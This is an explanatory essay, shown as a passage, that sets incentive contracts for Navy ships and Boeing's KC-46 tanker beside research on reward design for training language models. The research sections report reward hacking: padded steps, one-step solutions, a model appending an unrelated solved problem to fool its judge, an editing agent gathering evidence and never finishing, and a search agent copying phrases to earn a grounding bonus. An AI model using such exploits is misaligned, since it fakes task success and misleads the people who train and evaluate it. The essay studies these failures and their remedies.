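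The Navy also added more than $700 million in extra incentives to five of the six contracts, all except the one for the three ships that finished below target. Some of the payments rewarded things the cost share already encouraged. On the San Antonio ships, the Navy paid the builder to finish more of the heavy work on land, even though the same work cost about 50% more once the ship was in the water.

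The Virginia-class contract added a bonus for finishing no more than an agreed percentage above the target cost. Suppose the target is $100 million, the parties split overruns evenly, and the builder gets a lump sum of $2 million if the cost is $104 million or less. At $104 million, the builder loses $2 million through the split and gets $2 million back, so it earns its full target profit. GAO concluded that the Navy was in essence covering overruns up to the agreed percentage. The builder still gains 50 cents from each extra dollar it saves, so the bonus doesn't weaken that incentive. It acts like a higher target with a sudden loss just beyond it. A builder that expects to finish at $104.5 million would have a strong reason to cut half a million dollars, perhaps by skimping.

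Milestone payments were an additive blend, a sum in which each part pays out whether or not the others do. On two destroyers that were over cost and behind schedule, the builder still collected part of its milestone payments because they did not depend on cost. The San Antonio builder earned delivery incentives after the Navy agreed to move the deadlines. GAO counted $166 million in extra incentives paid for the delivered ships and found a mixed record. The submarines were early and the San Antonio ships were late, but the builders of both received extra payments.

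Builders could also recover money through repairs. On four ships with fixed-price-incentive contracts and guarantee clauses, GAO found that the government paid 89% of the cost of correcting defects, including profit for the builder. In one case from that review, described by Defense News (2016), the hull paint on the amphibious ship Somerset began to peel soon after delivery because the builder had prepared the surface badly. The Navy paid the builder $315,000 to repaint the ship. Under the British NEC contract, a client could refuse such a bill.

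A newer GAO review shows that the effect of the Navy's extra payments is still hard to judge. The defence department spent over $5.8 billion between fiscal years 2014 and 2023 on contract incentives and direct investments to support shipbuilders and their suppliers. It planned to spend another $12.6 billion through 2028, but had not yet fully determined what the spending had achieved.

### The KC-46 tanker

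In February 2011, Boeing won the competition to build the KC-46, a refuelling aircraft based on its 767 airliner. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Aircraft* (2012) describes a fixed-price-incentive contract worth $4.4 billion to design and build the first four aircraft, with a ceiling of $4.9 billion. A year after the award, the estimated cost was $900 million above the award value, but the ceiling limited the government's share of that increase to about $500 million.

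Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that both Boeing and the Air Force soon expected the cost to pass the ceiling. Boeing had assigned about 80% of its reserve for unexpected problems, with some five years of work left. Boeing must therefore have expected early on to pass the point of total assumption, and for most of its life the contract gave Boeing the same incentives as a fixed price. Shay Assad, the Pentagon's director of defence pricing, told reporters that this would motivate Boeing to stay below the ceiling, according to the magazine. Press reports at the time put the expected cost at about $5.2 billion.

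The programme's losses grew far beyond that. Boeing recorded another $565 million loss in the last quarter of 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Takes First KC-46 Charge Since 2024* (2026) puts the total at more than $7 billion, and Defense News' *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward to repricing* (2026) puts it at more than $8 billion. Boeing (2026) mentions no new tanker loss in its account of the defence division's third quarter of 2026.

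The aircraft also had persistent defects, including problems with the refuelling boom's actuator, fuel leaks, and poor visibility through the boom operator's cameras, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Cracks in the wings stopped deliveries for three months in 2025. In 2019 GAO reported that the Air Force was withholding 20% of the payment for each aircraft until Boeing fixed the deficiencies, and that the Air Force's share of the repair costs would exceed $300 million.

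The ceiling did not hold for the cameras, because an April 2020 agreement allowed the government to pay for design changes after a certain stage of the redesign. Inside Defense quotes GAO's view that this "effectively, reversed the original terms" of the contract. A price ceiling limits the client's costs only for work the contract already covers, and a client that urgently needs a working aircraft may agree to pay for more.

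### What the contract explains about the tanker

The ceiling determined who paid for the overrun on the development contract. Under a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, the Air Force would have reimbursed Boeing's extra costs and paid a minimum fee. The ceiling doesn't explain why the work cost so much.

Much of the loss came from building later aircraft, so the whole loss should not be set against the $4.9 billion ceiling. The first two production batches were firm-fixed-price options, according to the Department of Defense's *KC-46A December 31, 2011 SAR*, so Boeing bore the whole overrun on them. Defense News' *Strike, fixed-price contracts leave Boeing defense bleeding cash* (2024) links a $661 million tanker charge that year partly to a machinists' strike and Boeing's decision to stop making most other 767s. The 2025 charge came from supply-chain costs and production support at the factory.

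Boeing's bid was another cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the company bid low because it expected to recover the money through foreign sales, but it has sold only ten tankers abroad. Bidding low in the hope of later business can lose money under any contract that limits the price. A higher ceiling would have reduced Boeing's loss, but the government would have paid more for the company's misjudgement.

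The defects fit the theory that a supplier beyond the point of total assumption will skimp, but they don't prove it. GAO warned in 2012 that Boeing would be developing, testing and producing the aircraft at the same time, which could lead to late and expensive fixes under any contract. Boeing's recent conduct also counts against the simplest version of the theory. In 2025 it spent more on quality and engineering support at its own expense, and factory rework fell by 20%. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said this spending would help Boeing meet its delivery commitments, and linked better performance to the next order.

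That order could be for up to 75 more tankers, which the Air Force plans to buy from Boeing without a competition. Price negotiations were due to start in autumn 2026. Ortberg called the old agreement a "bad contract" and wants a price on which Boeing can make money. Boeing may therefore recover part of its loss on the first contract through a higher price on the second. If so, looking only at the final cost of the first contract would overstate what the ceiling saved the government.

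## A maths model paid partly for correct steps

The US Navy's milestone payments rewarded stages of the work even when a ship was over budget. *SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Amazon and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested a similar reward on a language model that solves maths problems. It based 60% of the reward on whether the whole solution seemed right and 40% on the share of steps that seemed right. This blend did worse than all three of the other ways the paper tried of using the same judgements.

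### A judge trained without answer keys

Marking steps by hand is expensive, and automatic marking usually relies on a known answer. Rahman and colleagues wanted a judge that needed neither human markers nor a known answer, so that researchers could eventually use it for tasks without an answer key, such as long-term planning.

The researchers took 8,000 maths problems and had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each, divided into steps. A larger model then marked every step as correct or incorrect without seeing the right answer. Because a single marking is unreliable, it marked each solution 16 times, and the researchers kept one marking that matched the majority on every step. They trained the judge, which started as another copy of the 14-billion-parameter model, on about 63,000 solutions marked this way.

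They tested the judge on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The best version scored 67.5 out of 100. A judge trained on markings by a model that had seen the right answers scored 66.4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9. Voting therefore made up for not having the right answers, but the best version was still wrong in roughly a third of cases.

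The version of the judge with the best test score wasn't the best one to train with. A version that explained each mark before giving it scored only 65.7 on ProcessBench, but a maths model trained on its verdicts reached 41.13% accuracy, against 34.0% with the judge that gave marks without explanations. In the paper's fuller results, the gap on the same tests is only about 3 points, so its size is uncertain. The comparisons below use the judge that explains its marks.

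The researchers also tried rewarding the model, without a judge, for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers. Accuracy collapsed after 150 training steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward.

### Four ways to use the marks

The model being trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, has half as many parameters as the judge. Rahman and colleagues first trained it on 113,000 worked solutions to write its steps in a format the judge could read. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, sampling 16 solutions to each.

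The simplest reward was the judge's final verdict, 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The step marks affected it only indirectly, because the judge wrote them before reaching the verdict. The blend added them explicitly:

**reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × share of steps marked correct**

Another rule, Selective Advantage, used the marks to decide which steps the training should affect. If a solution scored above its group's average, training reinforced only the steps marked correct, and if it scored below, training discouraged only the steps marked incorrect.

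The last rule came from *RL Tango* (2025). In a solution with K steps, each correct step scores 1/K and each incorrect step scores −1/K. Dividing by K was meant to stop the model from preferring longer or shorter solutions. Rahman and colleagues rescaled the step scores and the verdict separately within the group, then gave the step scores a weight of 20% and the verdict 80%.

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition-style problems: MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American school competition.

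| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random, decided by a coin flip | 29.67% (no improvement) |
| Known answer | 38% |
| Judge's verdict alone | 41.13% |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of correct steps | Lowest of the four judge-based rules (no figure stated) |
| Step marks used only where they agree with the verdict | 44.0% |
| Step scores divided by the number of steps | 41.19% |

Across six maths tests, the model trained on the judge's verdict alone averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when trained with known answers and 34.5% before this training. This is surprising because the judge is imperfect. The judge may have worked better because it can reject a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, which an answer check would accept, but the researchers did not test this.

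Some of these differences come down to very few questions. Each AIME paper has 30, so one more correct answer raises the three-test average by 1.1 points. The judge led known answers by only one question on each paper. With 16 sampled solutions per question, its lead on the 2025 paper was wider, at 22.7% against 15.8%. The judge's advantage is therefore probably real for this model, but the 2.9-point gap between the best rule and the verdict alone equals fewer than three AIME questions.

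### Step inflation

Suppose one step of a five-step solution is wrong, so its share of correct steps is 0.80. If the model spreads the same reasoning over 20 steps, still with one wrong, the share rises to 0.95. At a weight of 40%, this adds 0.06 to the reward, although the mistake and the answer are the same. Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation.

Splitting a flawless solution into more steps doesn't raise its score, since 5 out of 5 and 20 out of 20 both score 1. Padding raises the reward only when the judge marks something wrong, so the incentive to pad is strongest on problems the model can't solve. Suppose all 16 solutions to a hard problem contain one wrong step and fail, and that eight have five steps and eight have 20. The short ones score 0.32 and the long ones 0.38. GRPO rescales these rewards to −1 and +1, the same values it would produce under the verdict alone if eight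 solutions had failed and eight had succeeded. With the verdict alone, all 16 failures would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

The habit then spread to problems the model could solve. One problem was to find the sum of the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After 80 training steps the model solved it in 19 steps, and after 270 training steps it took 39 to reach the same correct answer, 70. In one of the new steps, the model wrote only that it had to understand the problem and its notation. The longer solution also listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then discarded it. If the judge marked that slip as wrong, the reward would fall by 0.4/39, or about 0.01, half as much as for one wrong step in the 19-step version.

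The judge was also less reliable on longer solutions, marking few of their steps as wrong. This undermined Selective Advantage too, even though that rule gives no reward for extra steps. In a failed solution, the rule discourages only the steps marked incorrect, so a long failure with few such steps presumably escaped most of the penalty. Without a separate penalty on the number of steps, solutions under this rule kept getting longer throughout training.

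The 44.0% result therefore seems to depend on a step penalty, for which the paper gives no formula. The 60/40 blend had rules about layout but apparently no step penalty, so the ranking partly compares a reward that has the penalty with one that lacks it. A penalty might have improved the blend's result, but it would have added another weight to set.

Other researchers have found similar padding. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports unnecessary steps and nonsensical text in models trained on step scores, and *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that repetition raised the step reward while accuracy fell. Outside maths, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques that matched human ones. It wrote far too many, and after the researchers changed the measure to discourage this,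 it repeated identical critiques. Agents with longer tasks can do the same with actions, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of filling in web forms without ever submitting them.

But step scores can also shorten answers, depending on how the rule combines them. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared attempts step by step and cut average answer length by nearly a third relative to ordinary GRPO, while accuracy rose by 12.9%.

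### Writing the whole solution as one step

With the rule that divides by the number of steps and no step penalty, the model failed in the opposite way, by putting its entire solution into a single step.

The division does not prevent this, because GRPO rescales all the steps in the group together. If one solution is correct in a single step and another is correct in four, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0.25 for each step, which also totals 1. The five scores have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the single step becomes +2 and each of the four becomes −0.5. The rule then credits each step with its own rescaled score plus those of all later steps, so the first step of the four-step solution gets −2. Training therefore favours the one-step solution, although both are entirely correct.

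A single step also gave the judge less to mark. Rahman and colleagues found that the judge still tried to divide such a solution into parts, but typically approved the first part, which was enough to earn the credit. A step penalty stopped the collapse, but the rule then did only about as well as the verdict alone, so the step scores added almost nothing. *RL Tango* reported better results with the same division of the reward, an average relative gain of 25.5% over outcome-only training on five maths tests. It used known answers for the outcome part and kept training its judge alongside the model.

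A falling step count can have other causes. In *ExpRL* (2026), a model trained on step scores stopped dividing its answers into sections, and many had one section heading or none. Another version of the model, trained without a rule that clipped length, kept a much broader range of section counts. *ExpRL* attributes the change more to the clipping than to the step scores, though the two runs started from different models.

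### Appending a solved problem

Rahman and colleagues found the most damaging exploit when they rewarded the verdict alone without checking the layout. The model attempted the problem it had been given, then added an unrelated problem it could solve. The judge graded the added problem and awarded a perfect score.

In one example, a problem about a walker's speed had the correct answer 204. The model answered 2.5, then twice multiplied a small matrix by −½, and received a score of 1. Judges that marked solution steps were giving perfect rewards within 50 to 100 training steps, while the judge that gave only a verdict did not do so until about step 400. In each case, accuracy on the real tests fell to nearly zero.

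Three layout rules stopped this by requiring one answer section, one boxed answer and nothing after the answer. A program checks them and multiplies the reward by zero if the solution breaks any of them, so a high score elsewhere can't compensate. The program checks only the layout, so a wrong solution that follows the rules still earns full marks if it convinces the judge.

### Payment per activity in a contract

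The closest contractual equivalent is NEC4's fixed-price Option A, under which the client pays for each completed activity on a list that the parties price before work starts. Splitting a £100,000 activity into four would give four prices that total £100,000, so the supplier would gain nothing.

The 60/40 blend has no such list. The model decides what counts as a step after it has seen the problem, and every step carries equal weight, whether it is the main idea of the proof or the addition of 21 to 49. Similarly, a builder with one bad room in five could raise the pass rate from 80% to 95% by dividing the same floor into 20 inspection areas. Under the rule that divides by the number of steps, the builder would instead ask for one inspection of the whole house.

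An agreed schedule of steps would prevent both, but someone would have to write it. Many maths problems have several valid solutions of different lengths, so a fixed list would penalise a good but unexpected method. A penalty on the number of steps is easier to apply, but it can discourage a long argument that the problem needs.

Another option is to score a solution by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, did this after finding that adding up step scores led a model to keep the introductory thinking, which scored well, and omit the solution, where it risked mistakes. With the worst-step rule, one bad step lowers the score as much in a 20-step solution as in a 5-step one, so padding doesn't dilute it. But each extra step is another chance of a low score. Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions shrink to one step or none, so they changed how they compared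 solutions of different lengths.

### Blends that never see the right answer

Both parts of the 60/40 blend came from the same judge, so it was not a mix of outcome and process rewards in the usual sense. A solution that misled the judge about its steps could also get a favourable verdict, and the known answer was never used to correct either score. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on a learned step judge as the main reward for this reason. Rewarding steps only when the outcome is right would remove the 0.06 gain from padding a failed solution, but it requires a reliable check of the outcome.

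The experiments covered only maths, which has answer keys, although the method is meant to work without them. Rahman and colleagues chose maths so that they could compare their judge with known answers. The models that wrote, marked, judged and learned from the solutions all belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. They may share blind spots, in which case the judge would tend to approve the mistakes the trained model is prone to make.

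A small amount of true-answer checking may be enough to limit the problem. Cheng and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and got their best result, an average of 53.3% on five tests, when they supplemented their step scores with 10% true-answer rewards. The model that Rahman and colleagues trained on verdicts alone averaged 52.9% on the same tests, but the comparison is rough because the two teams used different training data and judges.

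## A video-editing agent paid for each good step

In the maths experiments, one judge gave both the verdict and the step marks. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, used a different judge model for each part of the reward. They trained an agent to edit film trailers, a job that takes dozens of actions and has no single right answer. Rewarding good steps throughout training gave the agent a lower overall score than rewarding the outcome alone, but phasing out the same step reward partway through training gave it the highest score.

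### Four editing jobs and two judges

The researchers took 49 films and their released trailers and divided trailer-making into four jobs. They trained the agent on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from the other six. The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. It could view frames and run editing commands, but it could not hear audio, so it read text descriptions of the sound.

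| Job | What the agent does | What decides the final score | Turns per attempt before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the right shots from 21 to 36 candidates | Overlap with the shots in the real trailer | 22 |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | Agreement with the real order | 15 |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each shot starts and ends | 40% a timing formula, 60% a judge model | 22 |
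| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions, and produces the finished video | A judge model alone | 87 |

A turn is one request to the model and may include several tool calls. An attempt can last at most 100 turns. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and a missing or invalid file scores zero. For Rough Cut and Fine Cut, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the video against a weighted list of points, such as whether the dialogue is audible. It grades the video twice, once with the released trailer for comparison and once without it.

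A second Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores each turn three times, and the researchers average the scores. A turn earns +1 if it finds relevant information, makes a verified correction or clearly advances the edit. Routine file operations and repeated checks earn 0, and errors or false claims of having checked something earn −1.

They trained the agent with GRPO for 50 updates, using eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. The signal for each turn was

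**rescaled final score + weight × rescaled process score**

The first term is the same for every turn in an attempt. The second compares the turn's mark with the marks for the same-numbered turn in the other attempts at the task. The blend is additive, so a good turn earns credit even if the agent never delivers a trailer.

One run used the final score alone, and another kept the weight at 0.5 throughout. A third held it at 0.5 until update 20, then lowered it along a curve to 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30. Zhao and colleagues tested each trained agent four times on every task and averaged the results.

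| | Before training | Outcome only | Process reward, fixed weight | Process reward, faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| **All 81 tasks** | **0.284** | **0.413** | **0.334** | **0.447** |
| Attempts cut off by the budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
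| Tool calls per attempt | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |

The figure of 0.46 follows from the other scores in its column.

### Why the agent stopped finishing

With the fixed weight, the process score kept rising while the final score on the training tasks fell after update 30. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. On Narrative Sequencing, it took 15 turns before training and 85 afterwards. On Content Selection, its score of 0.482 was about what submitting every candidate shot would have scored (0.478), probably because many attempts ended without a valid answer.

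The marking rules may explain the rise in turns. Suppose that at turn 30, four of the eight attempts inspect another clip and earn +1. The other four write out an answer they have already reached, which is a routine file operation and earns 0. Rescaling turns these marks into +0.94 and −0.94, and the weight halves them to +0.47 and −0.47. The process term therefore discourages handing in the answer. The outcome term can outweigh this only when the attempts that hand in their answers have clearly better final scores than the rest. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

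The judge's rule against repetition was too narrow to prevent this. It penalised an agent only for running the same command with the same result three turns in a row, and only when there was also evidence that the work was redundant, so an agent could avoid the penalty by looking at slightly different frames each time. Unlike the maths model's padded steps, the editing agent's extra turns were real actions, and many were probably useful on their own. But 80 useful turns leave little room to finish, and the reward did not penalise the use of turns until the agent ran out of them. A builder paid for each useful site survey would have a similar reason to put off laying the foundations.

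### Why Fine Cut gained

Training on the final score alone raised the score by only 0.05 on Fine Cut, compared with at least 0.15 on each of the other jobs. That reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, which works badly when an attempt mixes good and bad turns.

The researchers measured this mixing by having the process judge rate each turn in the untrained model's attempts. On Fine Cut it rated 17% of turns good, 36% bad and the rest neutral, so an average attempt of 87 turns contained about 15 good turns and 31 bad ones. If the attempt's final video beat the others in its group, training would reinforce the good and bad turns alike. On the other three jobs, 43% to 55% of turns were good and only 9% to 12% were bad, so reinforcing a whole successful attempt mostly reinforced good work. The researchers' mixing score is 0 when the non-neutral turns are all good or all bad, and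 1 when good and bad turns are equal in number. Fine Cut scored 0.65 and the other jobs between 0.30 and 0.39.

A process reward can credit the 15 good turns without crediting the 31 bad ones. The process reward also did less damage on Fine Cut, because the untrained agent already used most of its 100 turns there and had little room for more padding. With the fixed weight, the trained agent used 85 turns, slightly fewer than before training.

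The agent kept much of what it had learned from the step reward after that reward was faded out. It viewed 130 frames per attempt, against 84 for the agent trained on outcomes alone, and never submitted work without looking at an image. In the last 20 updates, when only the final score counted, it finished far more often. But some of the effort inflation remained. It made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent, and on Rough Cut it took 54 turns instead of 38 for a slightly lower score. Nearly nine-tenths of its overall lead came from Fine Cut.

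Fading might not work as well in a contract. A supplier who knew that payment for surveys would end in June would do as many as possible before then and few afterwards. An agent in training can't plan around the schedule, because each update depends only on current scores. It therefore keeps a habit learned early unless training on the final score removes it.

The evidence that mixing is the cause is limited. Fine Cut is also the only job scored entirely by a judge model and the only one about sound. The process judge could not listen to audio, so its marks on Fine Cut depended on images, text and measurements. The same judge measured the mixing, so any bias in its marks would affect both results.

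The researchers chose updates 20 to 30 for the fade after seeing how the fixed-weight run went wrong, and they started the faded run from that run's state at update 20. Someone with a new task would presumably need a trial run to find the right moment. The researchers trained each version only once, so the four tests of each agent show how much its attempts vary, but not how much a second training run would differ. They also didn't try a smaller fixed weight, so the benefit of fading may come partly from using less process reward overall.

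More detailed feedback did not help by itself. The researchers also trained the agent to match, word by word, the predictions of a frozen copy of its original self that had extra information. When the copy had reference answers, the agent scored 0.277, about the same as before training. When it had suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044. These runs used one attempt per task instead of eight, so the scores are not directly comparable.

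### Whether an outcome reward is enough

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that process rewards often make up for too few attempts. With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO learns only from groups that mix successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts contains both with probability

**1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For a hard task with p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, using 32 attempts per task and rewarding only those that passed every test. The share of ordinary test tasks it solved rose from 32% to 83%. Using eight attempts per task instead lowered performance by 16.4 percentage points, although that training run also included only a quarter as many attempts in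 total. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests lowered it by 1.8 points.

Those results may not apply to video editing. Pu and colleagues tried partial credit for the final state but not marks for each turn, and their tasks have exact tests. Fine Cut has graded scores, so eight attempts would rarely all score the same, and the main difficulty is telling which turns deserve the credit. More attempts would also help with that, because good turns should appear more often in the better attempts. The outcome-only agent in the video study had eight attempts per task, so a larger group might have narrowed its gap on Fine Cut.

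Adding attempts to get a mix of successes and failures takes much more compute as tasks get longer. Suppose a task consists of independent parts and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes ten parts in 11% of attempts, and a group of 32 attempts almost always includes both successes and failures. With 20 parts, it succeeds in 1.2% of attempts, and the chance of a mixed group falls to 31%. Raising it to 81% would take more than 140 attempts per task. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) shows more generally that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. But it includes a warning that rewarding an agent for reaching intermediate points can steer it towards a poor solution if the points are badly chosen.

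Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, question the need for a separate process reward on other grounds. They prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward already gives credit to steps when several attempts begin with the same text. The shared opening receives the average score of the attempts that use it, so if three attempts share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, the opening gets 0.33. If the whole group's average is 0.42, training discourages that opening, even though it led to the best attempt. They reduce this problem by dividing the training weight of shared text by the number of attempts that share it, which raised average accuracy in three of four comparisons on maths problems.

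Sullivan and Koller's proof doesn't make an explicit process reward redundant. The hidden step credit was presumably already present in the outcome-only video run, and the explicit reward still improved Fine Cut. The hidden credit also applies only while attempts share identical text. Attempts of 65 or more turns probably diverge early, so most turns would get only their own attempt's score. Sullivan and Koller found some shared text in almost every group, but they tested models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on maths.

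Extra feedback has helped in other work on long tasks. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models of three sizes to plan trips that satisfied budgets and preferences. Rewarding only complete success was not the best choice at any size. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the best reward began with partial credit and ended with success only, much like the fade in the video study. Compared with success-only training, it raised success from 33.8% to 34.9% at the smaller size and from 46.6% to 49.9% at the larger. At 7 billion parameters, constant partial credit did best, at 62.8%, compared with 60.9% for success only and 57.0% for the staged reward.

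Training with constant partial credit, however, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on unrelated question-answering tests from 41.9% to 36.7%. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for the finished plan rather than for each step, and they used eight attempts per task, which Pu and colleagues consider too few. Their results therefore support feedback richer than pass or fail, but don't show that a judge should mark every turn.

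*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) supports scoring every turn and adding those scores to the outcome reward. It cites gains for agents that operate screens, play text games and write code. The video study suggests that this combined reward can work for a while, then fail once the agent learns to collect good scores without finishing the task.

The design of the process reward can also limit the padding. *ZeroVLN* (2026) trains a navigation agent with credit for progress and for finding relevant objects, so it can learn even when every attempt fails, but caps the number of discoveries that earn credit. *HIPIF* (2026) uses process rewards only to penalise steps that the environment shows to be wrong, such as repeating an action and getting the same result. Either rule would probably have weakened the editing agent's incentive to keep looking, but Zhao and colleagues tried only the fade.

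Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the cost of an attempt and the quality of the final check. Pu and colleagues make a good case for spending the money on more attempts when tests are exact and attempts are cheap. Early process reward looks more useful when an attempt takes 65 turns and a model has to grade the result.

### Whether the agent fooled the final judge

Zhao and colleagues found that the agent gamed the process score, and the drop in the final score revealed this. Their experiment could not reveal gaming of the final check in the same way, because Gemini 3.1 Pro provided the training reward on Rough Cut and Fine Cut and also graded the test. An agent that had learned to game this judge would have scored higher in both training and testing.

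The researchers gave the agent no network access and hid the reference answers from it. The final judge graded the finished video and gave no credit for edits that the agent had only listed in a file. These measures block some simple tricks, but a sound mix that the judge overrates would still score well. A different model gives the process marks, which keeps the two scores separate, but both models come from Google and may share some preferences.

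Human viewers could provide an independent check. *Crayotter* (2026), which describes another 9-billion-parameter video-editing agent, includes blind preference tests with people. Zhao and colleagues report no human ratings. Their largest gain was on Fine Cut, where the score depends entirely on the judge. On the two jobs scored only by formula, the faded reward did 0.052 better than outcome-only training on Narrative Sequencing and 0.017 worse on Content Selection.

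## Bonuses for effort paid only when the answer is right

Zhao and colleagues' editing agent was trained on an additive blend of rewards, so it earned credit for a useful turn even if it never delivered a trailer. They dealt with this by phasing the credit out. Other researchers keep a process or effort bonus throughout training but give it only when the final result is right, which makes it a gated reward.

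Suppose a right answer is worth 0.6 and good process up to 0.4, the same weights as in the maths blend that failed. Training could push an agent towards either of two policies. Policy A gets 30% of answers right, with an average process score of 0.5. Policy B gets only 10% right, but its steps look excellent and score 0.95.

| | Right answers | Process score | Additive blend | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
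| Policy A | 30% | 0.5 | 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38 | 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 |
| Policy B | 10% | 0.95 | 0.06 + 0.38 = 0.44 | 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.10 |

The additive blend favours B, although B is right a third as often. Raising the process score from 0.5 to 0.95 adds 0.18 to the reward, as much as raising accuracy by 30 percentage points. Under the gate, better process pays only on right answers, so the same improvement adds about 0.05 to policy A's reward. (The figures assume that right and wrong attempts get the same process score.)

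The gate reduces the gain from trading accuracy for good-looking steps but doesn't eliminate it. A policy that is right 25% of the time with a process score of 0.95 earns a reward of 0.245 under the gate, slightly more than A. A smaller process weight would reduce the gain further.

### A score that rose while accuracy fell

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a training log, describes an agent that drifted from something like policy A towards something like policy B. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward was the sum of five parts. The main part was F1, which scores the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer from 0 to 1. The others were a grounding bonus for using words from the retrieved passages in the answer, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and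 malformed calls.

At training step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of test questions on average. By step 1,000, its training score had climbed to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training broke down around step 1,302, with answers running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the form of the reward was at fault, because an agent could always find some mix of bonuses to collect without being right.

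Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but in the log for step 1,000 it made about one search per question, with a grounding rate of about 88%. That pattern fits the reward better than frequent searching does, because an agent that searches once and copies a phrase from the results collects most of the grounding bonus and avoids most of the penalties, whether or not the phrase answers the question. If the agent was doing this, it was skimping on work while looking well informed.

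Verma's remedy was to multiply the four extra parts by a factor that depends on F1:

**reward = F1 + gate × (grounding bonus − penalties)**

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. If the extra parts total 0.4, a wrong answer earns 0.4 under the sum and nothing under the gate, and a perfect answer earns 1.4 under the sum and 1.29 under the gate. Verma prefers this gradual gate to an on-off switch because it rewards an almost-right answer with evidence slightly more than an almost-right guess. Verma also argues that the gradual gate keeps the reward differentiable, but this doesn't matter for GRPO, which never differentiates the reward.

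The gate also cancels the penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that fails after 20 searches gets zero reward, just as it would after one, so the reward doesn't discourage waste on questions the agent can't answer.

Verma then changed the reward or the training method in four ways and compared each version with the full gated one.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | Too many tool calls, then collapse. Verma stopped the run near step 600 |
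| All five parts added, no gate | Training survived, but the agent did worse |
| A constant factor in place of the gate | The worst of the four |
| Gate kept, control on the variety of outputs removed | Training survived, but performance zigzagged |

A constant factor only rescales the extra parts, so the third version is an additive blend too. Both additive versions did worse than the gated reward, but Verma gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The ungated version also didn't break down this time, which weakens the claim that adding the parts together caused the earlier breakdowns. Another possible cause, suggested by the last row, is that reinforcement learning tends to make a model's attempts more and more alike. Verma needed a separate control to prevent this even with the gated reward.

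Verma also planned to remove one part of the reward at a time, but none of those tests finished. The run without the grounding bonus ran out of memory around step 618. Verma paused the run without the penalty for tool calls around step 250 and had not started the one without the penalty for repeated searches. The log therefore provides better evidence for the gate than for any particular bonus or penalty behind it.

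The accuracy figures are uncertain too. Two evaluations of the best agent, both with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not reconciled them. Many earlier tests used only about 36 questions per dataset. If the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% was measured in tests that small, its margin of error would be about 8 points either way, even with six datasets combined. In another comparison, the gated agent averaged 28.2%, against 33.9% for Search-R1, a published search agent with 3 billion parameters.

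### How much the agent searches

Verma's agent searched too much when it was rewarded on F1 alone. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that their model searched too little when they rewarded only right answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two long answers to a question, with the option of searching Wikipedia or a library of scientific papers first. To make the training pairs, they had a language model answer each question once with a reference document and once without it, and counted the answer written with the document as better. This gave them over 27,000 pairs with a known right choice and no human marking.

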